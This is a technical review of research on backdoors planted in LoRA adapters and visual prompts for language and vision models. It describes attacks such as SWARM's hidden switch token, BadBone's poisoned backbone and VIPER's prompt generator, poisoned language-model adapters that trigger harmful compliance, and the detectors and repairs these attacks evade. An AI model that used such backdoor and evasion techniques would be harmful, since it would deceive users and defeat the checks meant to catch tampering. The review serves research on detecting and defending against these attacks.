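Across 75 poisoned adapters for five language models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. Monitoring all matrices instead of only the stable ones lowered the rejection rate for triggered prompts to 81.24%, and monitoring a random 5% lowered it to 54.94%.

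The threshold rejected 3.4% of clean prompts, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected if clean scores followed a normal distribution.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changes the activations instead of rejecting inputs. The method uses the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a language model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. In the paper's tests, loading a poisoned adapter shifted this direction more than loading a clean one did.

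LoRA-Patch adds a fixed vector to the activations in the last eight layers while the model runs. The vector mostly follows the base model's refusal direction, with a smaller component based on how the adapter changed that direction. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 76.77% to 38.97%, and accuracy on arithmetic problems fell by two points.

The benefit was smaller for adapters trained on common-sense questions, where the attack success rate (ASR) on Mistral-7B fell only from 78.59% to 71.12%. Attackers could also weaken the defence by training the adapter to preserve the refusal direction. For one attack on Llama-3-8B, this raised the ASR after patching from 21.21% to 60.61%.

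All five attacks in the study made the model comply with harmful requests. Steering a model towards refusal should help against such attacks even if it detects nothing specific to backdoors. The shift in the refusal direction might also come from training on harmful answers, since the clean adapter had no such training. A backdoor that inserts an advertisement might leave the refusal direction almost unchanged.

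Fu and Gao report that the backdoor quickly returned after LoRA-Patch, but the version they tested edits the adapter's weights. Huo and colleagues' method does not change the weights, so that result does not apply directly to it.

### Which signals could work for images

Weight-based signals are the best candidates for detecting backdoors in vision adapters, because a LoRA has the same structure in a ViT as in a language model. PEFTGuard's image result shows that a backdoor can leave a recognisable pattern in the weight update BA. Singular values and directions can also be computed for any LoRA, and Karayalçin and colleagues found that backdoors in fully trained ViTs depend on roughly a single direction. But Lelle's results suggest that a detection threshold set for one model or rank may fail on another.

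LoRAScan's score, which is based on bottleneck activations, could detect some triggers. A small patch covers only a few of the 196 tokens in a ViT-B/16, so it might cause the kind of isolated spike that raises the score. A faint pattern across the whole image could raise the activations of all tokens together and produce a much lower score.

A typical image adapter also has fewer matrices to monitor. A query-and-value LoRA on ViT-B/16 has 24 adapted matrices, and 5% of 24 is about one. The method works only when A is a separate matrix, so it can't monitor an adapter the publisher has already merged into the model.

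Refusal directions do not apply to an image classifier, which has no harmful requests to refuse. They could apply to a vision-language model that answers questions, but Huo and colleagues did not test one.

Defences that act during training, such as RoRA and the periodic resetting of federated adapters, can't be used to check whether a finished file is safe. Semantic probing examines finished LoRAs, but only those for image generators.

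### What a user can check today

Someone who downloads an adapter for an image classifier has several options, none of which can show that it is safe.

| Check or repair | What it requires | Evidence for vision adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on clean pictures | Labelled pictures | Finds a poor adapter, but poisoned ViT adapters were only 0.1 points less accurate than clean ones |
| Run Neural Cleanse on the adapted model | Clean pictures and one search per class | Weak on complete poisoned classifiers, and it missed the LoRA backdoors in merged models |
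| Run LoRAcle on the adapted model | Clean pictures and LoRA fits for every class | Good results on complete poisoned classifiers, but no test on a poisoned adapter |
| Train a PEFTGuard classifier | At least 100 or so clean and poisoned adapters for the same model | 99.67% accuracy in one image test with one trigger |
| Monitor bottleneck activations | An unmerged adapter and clean inputs | Language models only |
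| Prune the adapter | A way to choose how much to remove | Can work on images, but the user can't measure the ASR |
| Remove the main direction | An unmerged adapter and clean inputs | Language models only |

PEFTGuard has the most direct evidence, but it is practical mainly for a site that hosts many adapters for the same base model and could train one classifier to scan every upload. An individual user with a single ViT adapter would find it easier to run MM-BD or K-Arm on the adapted model. These two methods had the best average results on poisoned vision transformers, although Arazzi and Nocera did not test them on adapters. If either method flagged a class as suspicious, that would be a good reason to reject the file, but a normal result would be only weak evidence against a clean-label or unusually faint trigger.

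A user who has labelled pictures can avoid a malicious publisher's backdoor by training a new adapter instead of using the downloaded one, provided that the base model and the training pictures are clean. Training may not take much data, since Zanella and Ben Ayed trained their LoRAs on 16 pictures per class.

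## How backdoors work in visual prompts

A LoRA changes a model's weights, so it can directly change how a layer responds to a trigger. A fixed visual prompt has to work differently. Suppose a model were linear, with output Wx for a picture x. Adding a prompt v and a trigger t would give

W(x + v + t) = Wx + Wv + Wt

In a linear model with weights W, a trigger t adds Wt to the output whatever the prompt is, so no prompt could create a backdoor. Real networks are non-linear, and a prompt can push one into a state where the trigger has a much larger effect than usual.

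### BadVisualPrompt: a malicious prompt seller

Huang and colleagues published BadVisualPrompt, the first backdoor attack on visual prompts, in October 2023. In the attack, a customer sends labelled pictures to a prompt seller and gets back a frame 30 pixels wide to use with a public, clean model. The seller stamps a small black-and-white patch in one corner of 5% of the pictures, relabels those pictures as the target class, and trains the frame on both the clean and poisoned pictures.

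The researchers tested three convolutional networks and CLIP, whose image encoder was a vision transformer, on three datasets of small images. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.5% in all 12 combinations. Clean accuracy was at most 3.2 points lower than with a clean prompt, and sometimes higher.

The attack depended on how close the trigger was to the prompt. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for three prompt shapes.

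| Prompt shape | Distance to trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 0 pixels | 100% |
| Frame | 26 pixels | 84% |
| Frame | 54 pixels | 18% |
| Stripe | 19 pixels | 68% |
| Stripe | 68 pixels | 19% |
| Square patch | 18 pixels | 22% |

CLIP was the exception, and the attack worked on it even with the trigger in the centre of the picture. One possible reason is that attention can combine distant patches in the first block, whereas a convolutional network starts by combining neighbouring pixels. CLIP was also trained on different data, so the test doesn't show which difference caused the result.

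On ResNet-50, one of the convolutional networks, a larger patch or more poisoned data raised the attack success rate only to about 33% when the trigger was in the centre. Optimising the patch's pixels raised it to 62% on ResNet-50 and 96% on BiT-M, another convolutional network. The optimised patch also succeeded about 27% of the time on both models with a clean prompt, so the backdoor doesn't account for all of its success.

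### Seven defences against a poisoned prompt

Huang and colleagues tested seven defences against the original corner trigger.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each class | Missed many poisoned prompts, or flagged many clean ones on CLIP |
| MNTD | Trains a classifier on the outputs of many prompted models | AUC of 0.995 to 1 |
| Prompt classifier | Trains a small network on the prompts themselves | 100% correct |
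| SentiNet | Looks for a small region that controls the prediction | Accepted 0 to 35% of triggered pictures |
| STRIP | Overlays other pictures and checks whether the prediction persists | Accepted at most 1.4% of triggered pictures and rejected at most 3.7% of clean ones |
| Fine-Pruning | Sets the prompt's smallest values to zero | Lowered the ASR only at a large cost in accuracy, except on CLIP |
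| DAPAS | Cleans each picture with a denoising network | ASR below 5%, but clean accuracy of only 17 to 41% |

The paper concludes that all seven defences are ineffective or impractical, which seems too harsh on STRIP. An optimised trigger in the centre of the picture defeated STRIP on ResNet-50, where STRIP accepted 87% of triggered pictures, but on the other three models it accepted only 3 to 8%.

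The two trained detectors worked almost perfectly, even on triggers in positions absent from their training data. But they needed about 60 example prompts, and one CIFAR-10 prompt took about seven hours to train. Huang and colleagues point out that a customer with the resources to do this would not need to buy a prompt. A site that hosts many prompts might have those resources, just as a site that hosts adapters might have the resources to train PEFTGuard.

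The seller is in the same position as an adapter's publisher and could return a poisoned LoRA instead of a frame. A backdoor in a LoRA would probably depend less on where the trigger appears, because a LoRA changes how the model processes every token.

### SWARM: a token that switches the backdoor on

In *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is a cloud provider that trains a customer's prompt and then runs the finished model, so it can change the prompt at any time. The attack, SWARM, adds 50 ordinary prompt tokens to the input of a vision transformer, plus one "switch" token that the provider can attach or remove. The model classifies pictures containing the trigger correctly unless the switch token is attached, in which case it assigns them to the target class.

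Training combines three losses:

- The clean loss teaches the ordinary tokens to give both clean and triggered pictures their true labels.
- The backdoor loss applies when the switch token is present. It keeps the true labels for clean pictures and assigns the target label to triggered ones.
- The distillation loss keeps the features of clean pictures similar with and without the switch token.

The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture. Each training step first updates the ordinary tokens and the trigger, then freezes those tokens and updates the switch token and the trigger. This trains the pattern to be harmless with the switch off and effective with it on. When a random pattern replaced the trained one, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the switch on was 28%, compared with 76% for the full method.

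The main experiment used a ViT on 17 tasks with 1,000 labelled pictures each. With the switch off, average accuracy was 61.5% on clean pictures, the same as without an attack, and 60.8% on triggered ones. With the switch on, accuracy on clean pictures was 60.0% and the attack success rate was 97.9%. The switch token has only 768 values in ViT-B/16. It may have this effect through attention, since tokens that carry the trigger could match its key strongly while clean tokens match it only weakly.

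The backdoor is active only when the switch token is present, so a customer who tests the model without it will not find the backdoor. Yang and colleagues ran their detection tests without the token but measured the attack success rate with it. One detector, Scale-Up, had an AUC of 0.49, about the same as guessing. This confirms that the provider can hide the backdoor by removing the token, but it does not show that the token is hard to detect when present.

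In their more informative repair tests, they retrained the ordinary tokens on 1,000 clean pictures using three methods, then reattached the old switch token. The attack success rate was still about 96% or higher on all four datasets tested, so the switch token works even after the ordinary tokens change.

This threat model gives the attacker so much power that the backdoor may be unnecessary, since a provider that runs the model could change its answers directly. SWARM's advantage is that the trigger in the picture signals when to act, so the provider doesn't have to recognise the right moment.

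A LoRA could play the same role as a visual prompt if the provider kept it separate from the base model and loaded it only for some requests. A search found no study of a LoRA used this way with image classifiers. *LoRATK* (2024) describes a similar attack on language models, in which the attacker trains a malicious LoRA separately and merges it with a benign one, but the merge is meant to be permanent. The LoRA pairs in *LoRango* are also similar, because loading one file activates the other, but they attack image generators.

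Some prompt attacks need much less control. *Attack On Prompt* (2024) studied vision transformers that learn a series of tasks by training and selecting prompts. The attacker supplies a limited number of correctly labelled pictures and has no access to the model. The attack therefore has to influence which prompts the model selects and prevent later tasks from erasing the backdoor. A user who trains a LoRA on someone else's pictures faces the same kind of attacker.

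### BadBone: a backdoor in the model behind the prompt

The attacks on finished prompts fail if users train their own prompts on clean data. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BADBONE*, avoided this problem by poisoning the backbone. The attacker supplies the base model and prepares it in two alternating steps:

1. Freeze the backbone and train a prompt on pictures similar to the user's, to imitate what the user will do.
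2. Freeze that prompt and train the backbone to assign triggered pictures to the target class. Include clean pictures from the user's task and from ImageNet, so that the backbone still performs well on both.

The researchers repeated these steps twice. The trigger was a white 10 × 10 pixel square. After the user trained a new prompt on clean data, the results for ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Dataset | ASR: poisoned backbone | ASR: clean backbone | Clean accuracy: poisoned backbone | Clean accuracy: clean backbone |
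|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 12.4% | 91.0% | 51.6% |
| SVHN | 99.2% | 23.0% | 93.2% | 57.9% |
| EuroSAT | 96.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 75.7% |

The backdoor survives because prompt learning never changes the backbone's weights. The user's prompt doesn't have to resemble the attacker's. On ResNet-18, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 97.3% when the user trained a square patch instead of a frame. It was 97.6% when the attacker prepared the backbone with STL-10, a different set of photographs with similar classes. When the attacker used photographs of faces, the ASR was 79%, but the user's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 11.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

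The attack also depends on how the user matches the model's 1,000 ImageNet classes to the classes in the new task. When the trigger makes the backbone predict ImageNet class 1, the user's model outputs "automobile" only if the user has assigned class 1 to automobiles. Yang and colleagues assume that inexperienced users will follow the supplier's instructions.

Clean accuracy on the user's task rises sharply because the attacker has already trained the backbone on that task. This gain would make the poisoned model attractive, but a careful user might still notice that ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet had fallen from 76.2% to 72.0%.

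### Whether the backdoor really needs a prompt

Yang and colleagues describe the backdoor as dormant until a learned prompt and the trigger appear together. As evidence, they report that the backdoored backbone assigned triggered ImageNet pictures without a prompt to the target class only 0.1% of the time, the same rate as a clean backbone. But this test switched from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet pictures as well as removing the prompt, so the backdoor might still respond to the trigger on any CIFAR-10 picture, with or without a prompt. Testing triggered CIFAR-10 pictures without a prompt would show whether the backdoor needs one.

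In the same test, the reported error rates on triggered pictures are identical for the clean and poisoned versions of all three networks. This is unlikely to be correct, because the poisoned ResNet-50 was about four points less accurate than the clean one on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The matching rates may be a copying error.

Jin and colleagues' backdoor activates after fine-tuning, and they train it to stay dormant until then more directly than BadBone does. Unlike BadBone, they add a stage after poisoning the encoder that makes some other class score higher than the target on triggered pictures.

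Yang and colleagues tested six defences on CIFAR-10 models. The detectors Neural Cleanse and ABS missed all the poisoned models. A third detector, MNTD, flagged BiT-M but mostly missed the two ResNets. The repair methods NAD and D-BR did not remove the backdoor.

The sixth defence, CLP, prunes parts of the network that are unusually sensitive to changes in the input. It removed the backdoor from ResNet-18, but clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1%, so the researchers count it as a failure. However, 52.1% is only two points below the 54.1% that a clean ResNet-18 reaches with a prompt, so most of the lost accuracy was accuracy that the attacker had added.

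All the tested backbones were convolutional networks, so the results may not hold for vision transformers. A LoRA adapter could replace the user's prompt, since LoRA also freezes the backbone. The attacker would then train a LoRA in the first step. A search found no test of this attack, and the evidence on inherited backdoors under LoRA comes almost entirely from language models.

### BadCLIP: generating a prompt for each picture

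The attacks on finished prompts described above use the same prompt for every picture. Bai and colleagues had already used prompts that vary with the picture in BadCLIP in 2023. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of a text prompt for each class. In BadCLIP, a two-layer network generates part of the text prompt from the picture's features, so the trigger changes both the picture's features and the prompt's.

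Generating the text prompts instead of fixing them mattered most for classes absent from training. Across 11 datasets, a backdoor with fixed text prompts had an average attack success rate of 95.3% on the training classes but only 2.2% on new ones. With generated prompts, the rates were 99.5% and 99.0%, respectively.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) explains that the network amplifies a tiny change in the image features into a large change in the text features. Its detector searches for a faint pattern that makes the model assign unrelated pictures to the same class. It caught 94% of the poisoned models but also flagged some clean ones.

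In BadVisualPrompt, the attacker provides a prompt-learning service. An attack could also use a generator inside the image encoder, as Liu and colleagues did in 2026.

### VIPER: generating prompts inside the vision transformer

VIPER is the prompt-based attack from the paper that also tested LoRA and block expansion. The attacker publishes a small module on a public site and advertises it as a way to improve a vision transformer's accuracy. The module contains a two-layer network, g, which reads the features inside the model and generates prompt tokens:

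new tokens = g(h_{l−1})

input to layer l + 1 = h_l together with the new tokens

Here h_l is the output of layer l. In ViT-B/16, the module acts at layers 3, 6 and 9 and generates eight tokens at each. Later attention layers mix information from these tokens into the class token, which determines the prediction. The module has 2.3 million parameters, compared with 1.21 million for the LoRA in the same paper and 460,800 for 50 fixed tokens in every block.

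The network's non-linear step can remove weak signals completely. In the earlier rank-one example, a clean picture's features had a component of 0.1 in the trigger's direction and a triggered picture's had 3.0. Suppose one unit in the network subtracts 1 from this component and replaces any negative result with zero. Its output is 0 for the clean picture and 2 for the triggered one, so it changes the generated tokens only when the trigger is present. A LoRA layer has no such threshold and responds in proportion to the component, although its response to 0.1 may be too small to matter.

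Liu and colleagues train the network and a faint trigger together for 10 passes over the data, using the two equally weighted losses described earlier. The attack worked well even when the trigger could change each pixel value by only about 1/255, a quarter of the limit in the main experiments.

A backdoor attack can reach a high attack success rate (ASR) without generating a prompt for each image. Fixed prompts trained with the same kind of trigger averaged an ASR of 99.9% across six datasets, the same as VIPER's generated prompts. VIPER had higher average clean accuracy, at 87.8% compared with 82.8% for fixed prompts. Part of this gain may be unrelated to the backdoor, since a network that adapts to each image might also be more accurate without an attack.

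The attack success rate depends little on which layers contain the prompts or how many tokens each layer gets. On ImageNet100, it was at least 99.9% for every set of layers tested, including only the last four. With 4, 8 or 16 tokens per layer, it was at least 99.2% on every dataset. Liu and colleagues describe layers 3, 6 and 9 as the best compromise, but their tables show slightly higher clean accuracy for layers 1 to 4 (92.3%, compared with 91.4%). The paper's text gives two other figures for layers 3, 6 and 9, 92.2% and 93.7%, so small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret.

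The publisher doesn't need to know the user's task for the backdoor to work. VIPER, trained only on ImageNet100, had an average attack success rate of 99.96% on five other datasets. But the module lowered clean accuracy on four of them, so a user who tested it on a new task might reject it for not delivering the advertised improvement.

An adapter can serve the same role in an attack, because the attacker again publishes a small file. The closest match would be a bottleneck adapter, which also has a non-linear step between two layers and responds differently to each picture, though it changes existing tokens instead of adding new ones. Liu and colleagues did not include one in their comparison, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from generating prompts and how much from having a non-linear module.

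## What the direct comparison of adapters and prompts shows

A search found only one study that plants backdoors in the same image classifier through both adapters and prompts, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues. They argue that adapter security "has seen initial study" while the risks of prompts remain "critically unexplored", and that networks generating prompts for each image are the greater danger. Their generator, VIPER, is a strong attack, but LoRA and fixed prompts performed about equally well, and the experiments do not show that VIPER's advantages come from using prompts.

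### The studies behind the claim

The paper cites four works on adapters, and none of them studies backdoors.

- Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA for language models.
- Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues tested whether LoRA and block expansion stop a vision transformer from forgetting its original task.
- Ülkü, Tanrıöver and Akagündüz (2024), in *LoRA-NIR*, adapted vision transformers to near-infrared images, which are useful for monitoring plant health.
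- Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, used LoRA to defend vision transformers against adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that fool an ordinary model.

The work by Yuan and colleagues is the most closely related to security. An ordinary ViT-B classified 98.7% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but none of the pictures altered by a standard attack. With a LoRA trained on altered pictures, the model classified 50.0% correctly under the same attack, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell to 84.1%. Such altered pictures, known as adversarial examples, exploit weaknesses in a model that nobody has tampered with, so these results provide little evidence about backdoors that a publisher trains into an adapter.

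Image studies of adapter backdoors did exist. The reference list omits LoBAM, the federated lifespan study, BadSAM and PEFTGuard. It also omits *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, which concerns language models, and *When LoRA Betrays*, which came out in February 2026, possibly too late to include.

Yet the list includes two backdoor attacks through prompts, SWARM and BadCLIP. Others were available too, including BadVisualPrompt (Huang and colleagues, 2023) and *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which targets prompts that several clients train together for vision-language models. Yang and colleagues treat malicious visual prompts as an existing kind of attack in their work on BadBone. Judging by the paper's own references, researchers had studied prompt backdoors more than adapter backdoors. The claim of neglect is easier to defend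 for networks that generate prompts inside a vision transformer.

### Clean accuracy

The averages below follow from the paper's results on the six datasets.

| Attack | Type of module | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | Adapter | 83.11% | 99.8% |
| Block expansion | Adapter | 81.64% | 98.8% |
| SWARM | Fixed prompts with a switch token | 75.05% | 98.0% |
| Ordinary fixed prompts | Fixed prompts | 82.81% | 99.9% |
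| VIPER | Generated prompts | 87.77% | 99.9% |

LoRA and ordinary fixed prompts differed by only 0.3 points in average clean accuracy. LoRA was more accurate on Caltech101, OxfordPets and Food101, and the fixed prompts were more accurate on the other three datasets. VIPER was about five points more accurate than either.

This is easy to miss because the paper's main results table includes SWARM but not ordinary fixed prompts, which appear in a separate table. SWARM's low scores make fixed prompts look much weaker than LoRA. On Food101, for example, SWARM scored 57.1%, compared with 76.6% for ordinary fixed prompts. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, SWARM usually lost less than two points of accuracy compared with a clean prompt, so its low scores here may come partly from how Liu and colleagues adapted it to their benchmark.

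The size of VIPER's lead is also slightly uncertain. In the text, Liu and colleagues give averages of 82.50% for fixed prompts and 86.14% for VIPER, a gap of 3.6 points rather than 5.0. The figures for the individual datasets support the larger gap.

### The missing non-linear adapter

Liu and colleagues say VIPER does better because it responds to the input. They class LoRA and fixed prompts as modules that do not, although LoRA's output also depends on the picture. The paper also describes VIPER's generator as "a static, lightweight network".

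VIPER's non-linear step, the tokens it adds and its larger size could each explain its higher accuracy.

The benchmark includes one non-linear adapter, block expansion. Liu and colleagues group it with LoRA as a "linear" adapter, but each added block contains attention and an MLP, which are both non-linear. Apart from an unexplained drop on DTD, it did fairly well, averaging 87.7% on the other five datasets, compared with 86.5% for LoRA and 90.3% for VIPER. Because block expansion is many times larger than either, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the non-linear step.

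A bottleneck adapter would be a better control. With a width of 64 and two modules per block, it would have 2.38 million parameters, close to VIPER's 2.3 million. If it reached about 88% with the same trigger and training images, generated prompts would not be necessary to reach VIPER's accuracy. If it stayed near 83%, the added tokens would be a more likely explanation for the gap. A rank-16 LoRA, with about 2.4 million parameters, would show how much of the gap comes from size alone.

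*FullLoRA* contains another possible control, which nobody appears to have tried with a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues normalise the features before they enter the LoRA module by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the module non-linear. In their defence experiments on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 87.1% and added only 0.08 million parameters.

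*When LoRA Betrays* argues for Liu and colleagues' view by comparing a low-rank update to a low-pass filter, which preserves gradual changes and removes abrupt ones. By this argument, LoRA should have difficulty producing very different outputs for similar inputs, such as a picture and a copy with a faint trigger. But rank limits only how many directions an update can use, and the output can still change steeply along each one. LoRA's ASR of 99.8% also shows that it could separate clean and triggered pictures in this benchmark.

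### Functional fusion

Liu and colleagues found that the same few weights in VIPER serve both the ordinary task and the backdoor, which they call functional fusion. They tested this on ImageNet100. In the trained generator, 94.49% of the weights were smaller than 0.000001, and they called the other 5.51% active. They then separated the largest 5% of the active weights, the "core", from the rest. The core is 0.27% of the generator, or about 6,200 weights.

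| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ViT without VIPER | 86.16% | 0% |
| Complete VIPER | 91.44% | 100% |
| Core only | 91.10% | 100% |
| Other active weights only | 86.40% | 1.52% |
| Complete VIPER after training on random labels | 2.52% | 0% |

The core's 6,200 weights alone preserve almost all of VIPER's accuracy and its whole backdoor. Some of these weights could handle the ordinary task and others the backdoor, so the result doesn't show that each weight serves both purposes.

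To test whether the backdoor can be separated from VIPER's normal function, Liu and colleagues trained VIPER for one pass on triggered pictures with random labels (last row). This removed the backdoor but also nearly all of the clean accuracy, and they concluded that the two functions are inseparable.

A simpler explanation is that random labels damage the model. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 4/255, so a triggered picture is almost identical to the clean one. Training the model to give random answers for triggered pictures would probably ruin its answers for clean pictures too, even if it had no backdoor. The final accuracy was 84 points lower than that of a ViT without any module, so the training did far more than remove VIPER's benefit.

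Repeating the test on a clean generator would show how much of this damage occurs without a backdoor. Training on triggered pictures with their correct labels would test more directly whether the functions can be separated. If the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy stayed high, they would be separable. Arazzi and Nocera repair models with this kind of training, using a reconstructed trigger.

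Liu and colleagues did not run either fusion test on LoRA, block expansion or fixed prompts, so the results don't show that fusion is unique to generated prompts. The largest weights in a poisoned LoRA might also carry both functions. Liu and colleagues attribute LoRA's supposed weakness to "functional conflict", which also involves the same parameters serving two tasks. They treat this sharing as a strength in VIPER and as a handicap in LoRA, where they did not measure it.

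### The cost of removing the backdoor

Liu and colleagues argue that fusion creates a "hostage dilemma" in which a defender who removes the backdoor also destroys the model's usefulness. They call it "formidable" in the full paper and "unsolvable" in the conference abstract.

Their own results suggest a much smaller loss of accuracy. Removing the core lowered the ASR to 1.52% and left clean accuracy at 86.40%, about the same as without VIPER. The user loses the five points that VIPER added but still has a working model, as they would after uninstalling VIPER.

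The user could also train a replacement. On ImageNet100, ordinary fixed prompts reached 90.85% even with a backdoor in them, 0.6 points below VIPER. VIPER led the fixed prompts by more on Food101 (13.4 points) and OxfordPets (6.5 points). But on those two datasets and Caltech101, the ViT without any module had higher reported accuracy than VIPER, so a user would have little reason to keep VIPER. On the other three datasets, VIPER's largest lead over the fixed prompts was 4.8 points, on DTD.

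### The pruning test

The pruning test is the main evidence that VIPER is harder to remove than a LoRA backdoor. On ImageNet100, VIPER's attack success rate was still nearly 100% after the researchers pruned 90% of the generator, while the LoRA backdoor's rate collapsed after they pruned more than 60% of the adapter.

The paper does not specify which weights the researchers removed first, or whether they pruned LoRA's matrices A and B or the product BA. It also refers to "improved pruning" without explaining the improvement. These details matter because so many of VIPER's weights are close to zero. In a module of 1,000 weights with the same proportions, 945 would be near zero and 55 active. Removing the smallest 900 would leave all 55 active weights in place and hardly change the output.

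VIPER's survival at 90% is therefore weak evidence of resilience. The fusion experiment is stronger evidence, because VIPER kept an ASR of 100% after losing everything except its core, including 95% of its active weights. VIPER seems to withstand the removal of small weights very well, but its ASR fell to 1.52% without the core, which contains the largest weights. A defender who pruned the largest weights first would need to remove only 0.27% of the generator.

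LoRA may have done worse partly because of how its matrices are initialized. At a width of 768, the random values in A typically have a magnitude of about 0.02, which is 20,000 times the threshold for an active weight in VIPER. Pruning 60% of a LoRA therefore removes many weights that affect the output. B starts at zero, and its values may still be smaller than A's when training ends. For a square weight matrix, A and B have the same number of entries, so if every entry in B were smaller than every entry in A, removing the smallest half would delete B and make the update BA zero.

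LoRA's collapse could thus come from the pruning method rather than from how LoRA stores a backdoor. Pruning A and B separately, or removing the weakest singular directions of BA, would help distinguish these explanations. A fair comparison would also measure how much clean accuracy each module has lost when its backdoor stops working.

Liu and colleagues also tested VIPER against Neural Cleanse, which flagged the wrong class and reconstructed a trigger with an ASR of only 14.5%. They report no such test for LoRA, but a LoRA trained with a similar trigger might also escape detection, because Neural Cleanse is designed for small triggers and VIPER's covers the whole image.

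LoRA also gives an attacker an advantage that pruning tests do not measure, because a publisher can merge it into the base model. VIPER has to remain a separate component, which a user could uninstall, but it slows the model by only 0.06 milliseconds per picture, about 1%.

### The theoretical argument for fusion

The paper's appendix tries to prove that fusion is inevitable. It treats the generator's output as a linear function of its parameters φ, which is a reasonable approximation for small changes near the trained solution. A matrix C_c describes how the parameters affect the output for clean pictures, and C_a does the same for triggered ones. C stacks the two matrices, and Y contains the desired outputs after subtracting constants. Training is then equivalent to minimising

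‖Cφ − Y‖² + λ‖φ‖²

where the second term penalises large weights. The solution can be split into the singular directions of C. Its size along direction j is

σ_j / (σ_j² + λ) × (u_jᵀY)

Here σ_j measures how strongly a change in that direction affects the outputs, and u_jᵀY measures how much of the desired output lies along the matching output direction. If a direction affects both clean and triggered pictures, the two effects add up:

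‖Cv‖² = ‖C_c v‖² + ‖C_a v‖²

Liu and colleagues infer that shared directions have larger σ_j and that training makes the solution larger along them. They therefore conclude that removing these directions must harm both tasks.

The second step does not always hold, because the fraction σ_j / (σ_j² + λ) grows until σ_j equals √λ and then shrinks. If λ = 1, the fraction is 0.5 for σ_j = 1 but 0.3 for σ_j = 3. A direction with a strong effect on the output needs less weight to produce the same result, so whether the solution concentrates on shared directions also depends on Y.

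Even if it did, this would not explain why VIPER has such a small core, because a direction can involve every weight in the module and the penalty tends to spread values out. For example, if two weights must add up to 1, values of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.5λ, while 1 and 0 have a penalty of λ, so training tends to use both weights. The formula for the damage from pruning also leaves a gap, because it shows that the total loss rises, but all of that rise could come from the backdoor.

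Nothing in the argument is specific to prompts. As the earlier discussion of the benchmark noted, its four assumptions also fit a jointly trained LoRA. LoRA has about half as many parameters as VIPER, so it fits the assumption of limited capacity even better. The linear approximation works for LoRA too. As in the earlier discussion of federated averaging, small changes a and b to its two matrices change the output by approximately

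(Ba + bA)x

which is linear in a and b. If the proof were correct, LoRA should therefore show functional fusion and resist pruning as VIPER does. The reported collapse of LoRA means that the theory cannot explain the difference between the two modules.

### Other comparisons of LoRA and prompts

A search found no independent replication of the benchmark and no published code for it. The closest comparison on images concerns inherited backdoors. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, poisoned a CLIP model that uses a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Their attacker simulates several steps of the user's fine-tuning, then adjusts the model and a faint trigger so that the backdoor works after those steps. The attacker also uses a loss that keeps the model's ordinary predictions before fine-tuning close to those of a clean model.

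In the main comparison, the attacker used half of the classes in Caltech101 and the user fine-tuned on the other half. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.28% before fine-tuning. The results after fine-tuning were as follows:

| User's method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2% | 96.5% |
| LoRA | 93.8% | 99.5% |
| Prompt tuning | 90.3% | 94.1% |

Here LoRA was more accurate and more vulnerable than prompt tuning, the opposite of what the claim about prompts suggests. But the differences are small, and Li and colleagues do not specify the kind of prompt. They also do not report the trigger's ASR on a clean model after fine-tuning, so part of the attack's success may come from the optimised trigger.

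The same study tested on images whether LoRA removes ordinary inherited backdoors. When the attacker poisoned CLIP using ImageNet and the user trained a LoRA on one of five other datasets, the average ASR of the fixed-patch attack BadNets fell from 98% to 37%. It fell to 4% on Caltech101 but only to 64% on SUN397, a scene dataset. When the attacker and user had different classes from the same dataset, the average fell only from 96% to 82%. LoRA can therefore considerably weaken an inherited backdoor in a vision model, whereas Luong and Chen's ordinary LoRAs almost never removed one from a language model.

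Studies of language models also give little reason to rank LoRA and prompts by risk. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports one experiment with LLaMA in which an inherited backdoor kept an ASR of nearly 100% after users trained either a LoRA or any of three kinds of prompt. Full fine-tuning lowered it to 14%. On RoBERTa, the ASR varied widely with the kind of prompt, averaging 90% with one version of the P-tuning method and 59% with another.

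*Last One Standing* (2023) compares attacks that poison the training data for LoRA and for learned text prompts on GPT2-XL. The attack success rate rose with the share of poisoned data for both methods. Both were much more vulnerable than in-context learning, in which the user puts examples in the input without training any parameters.
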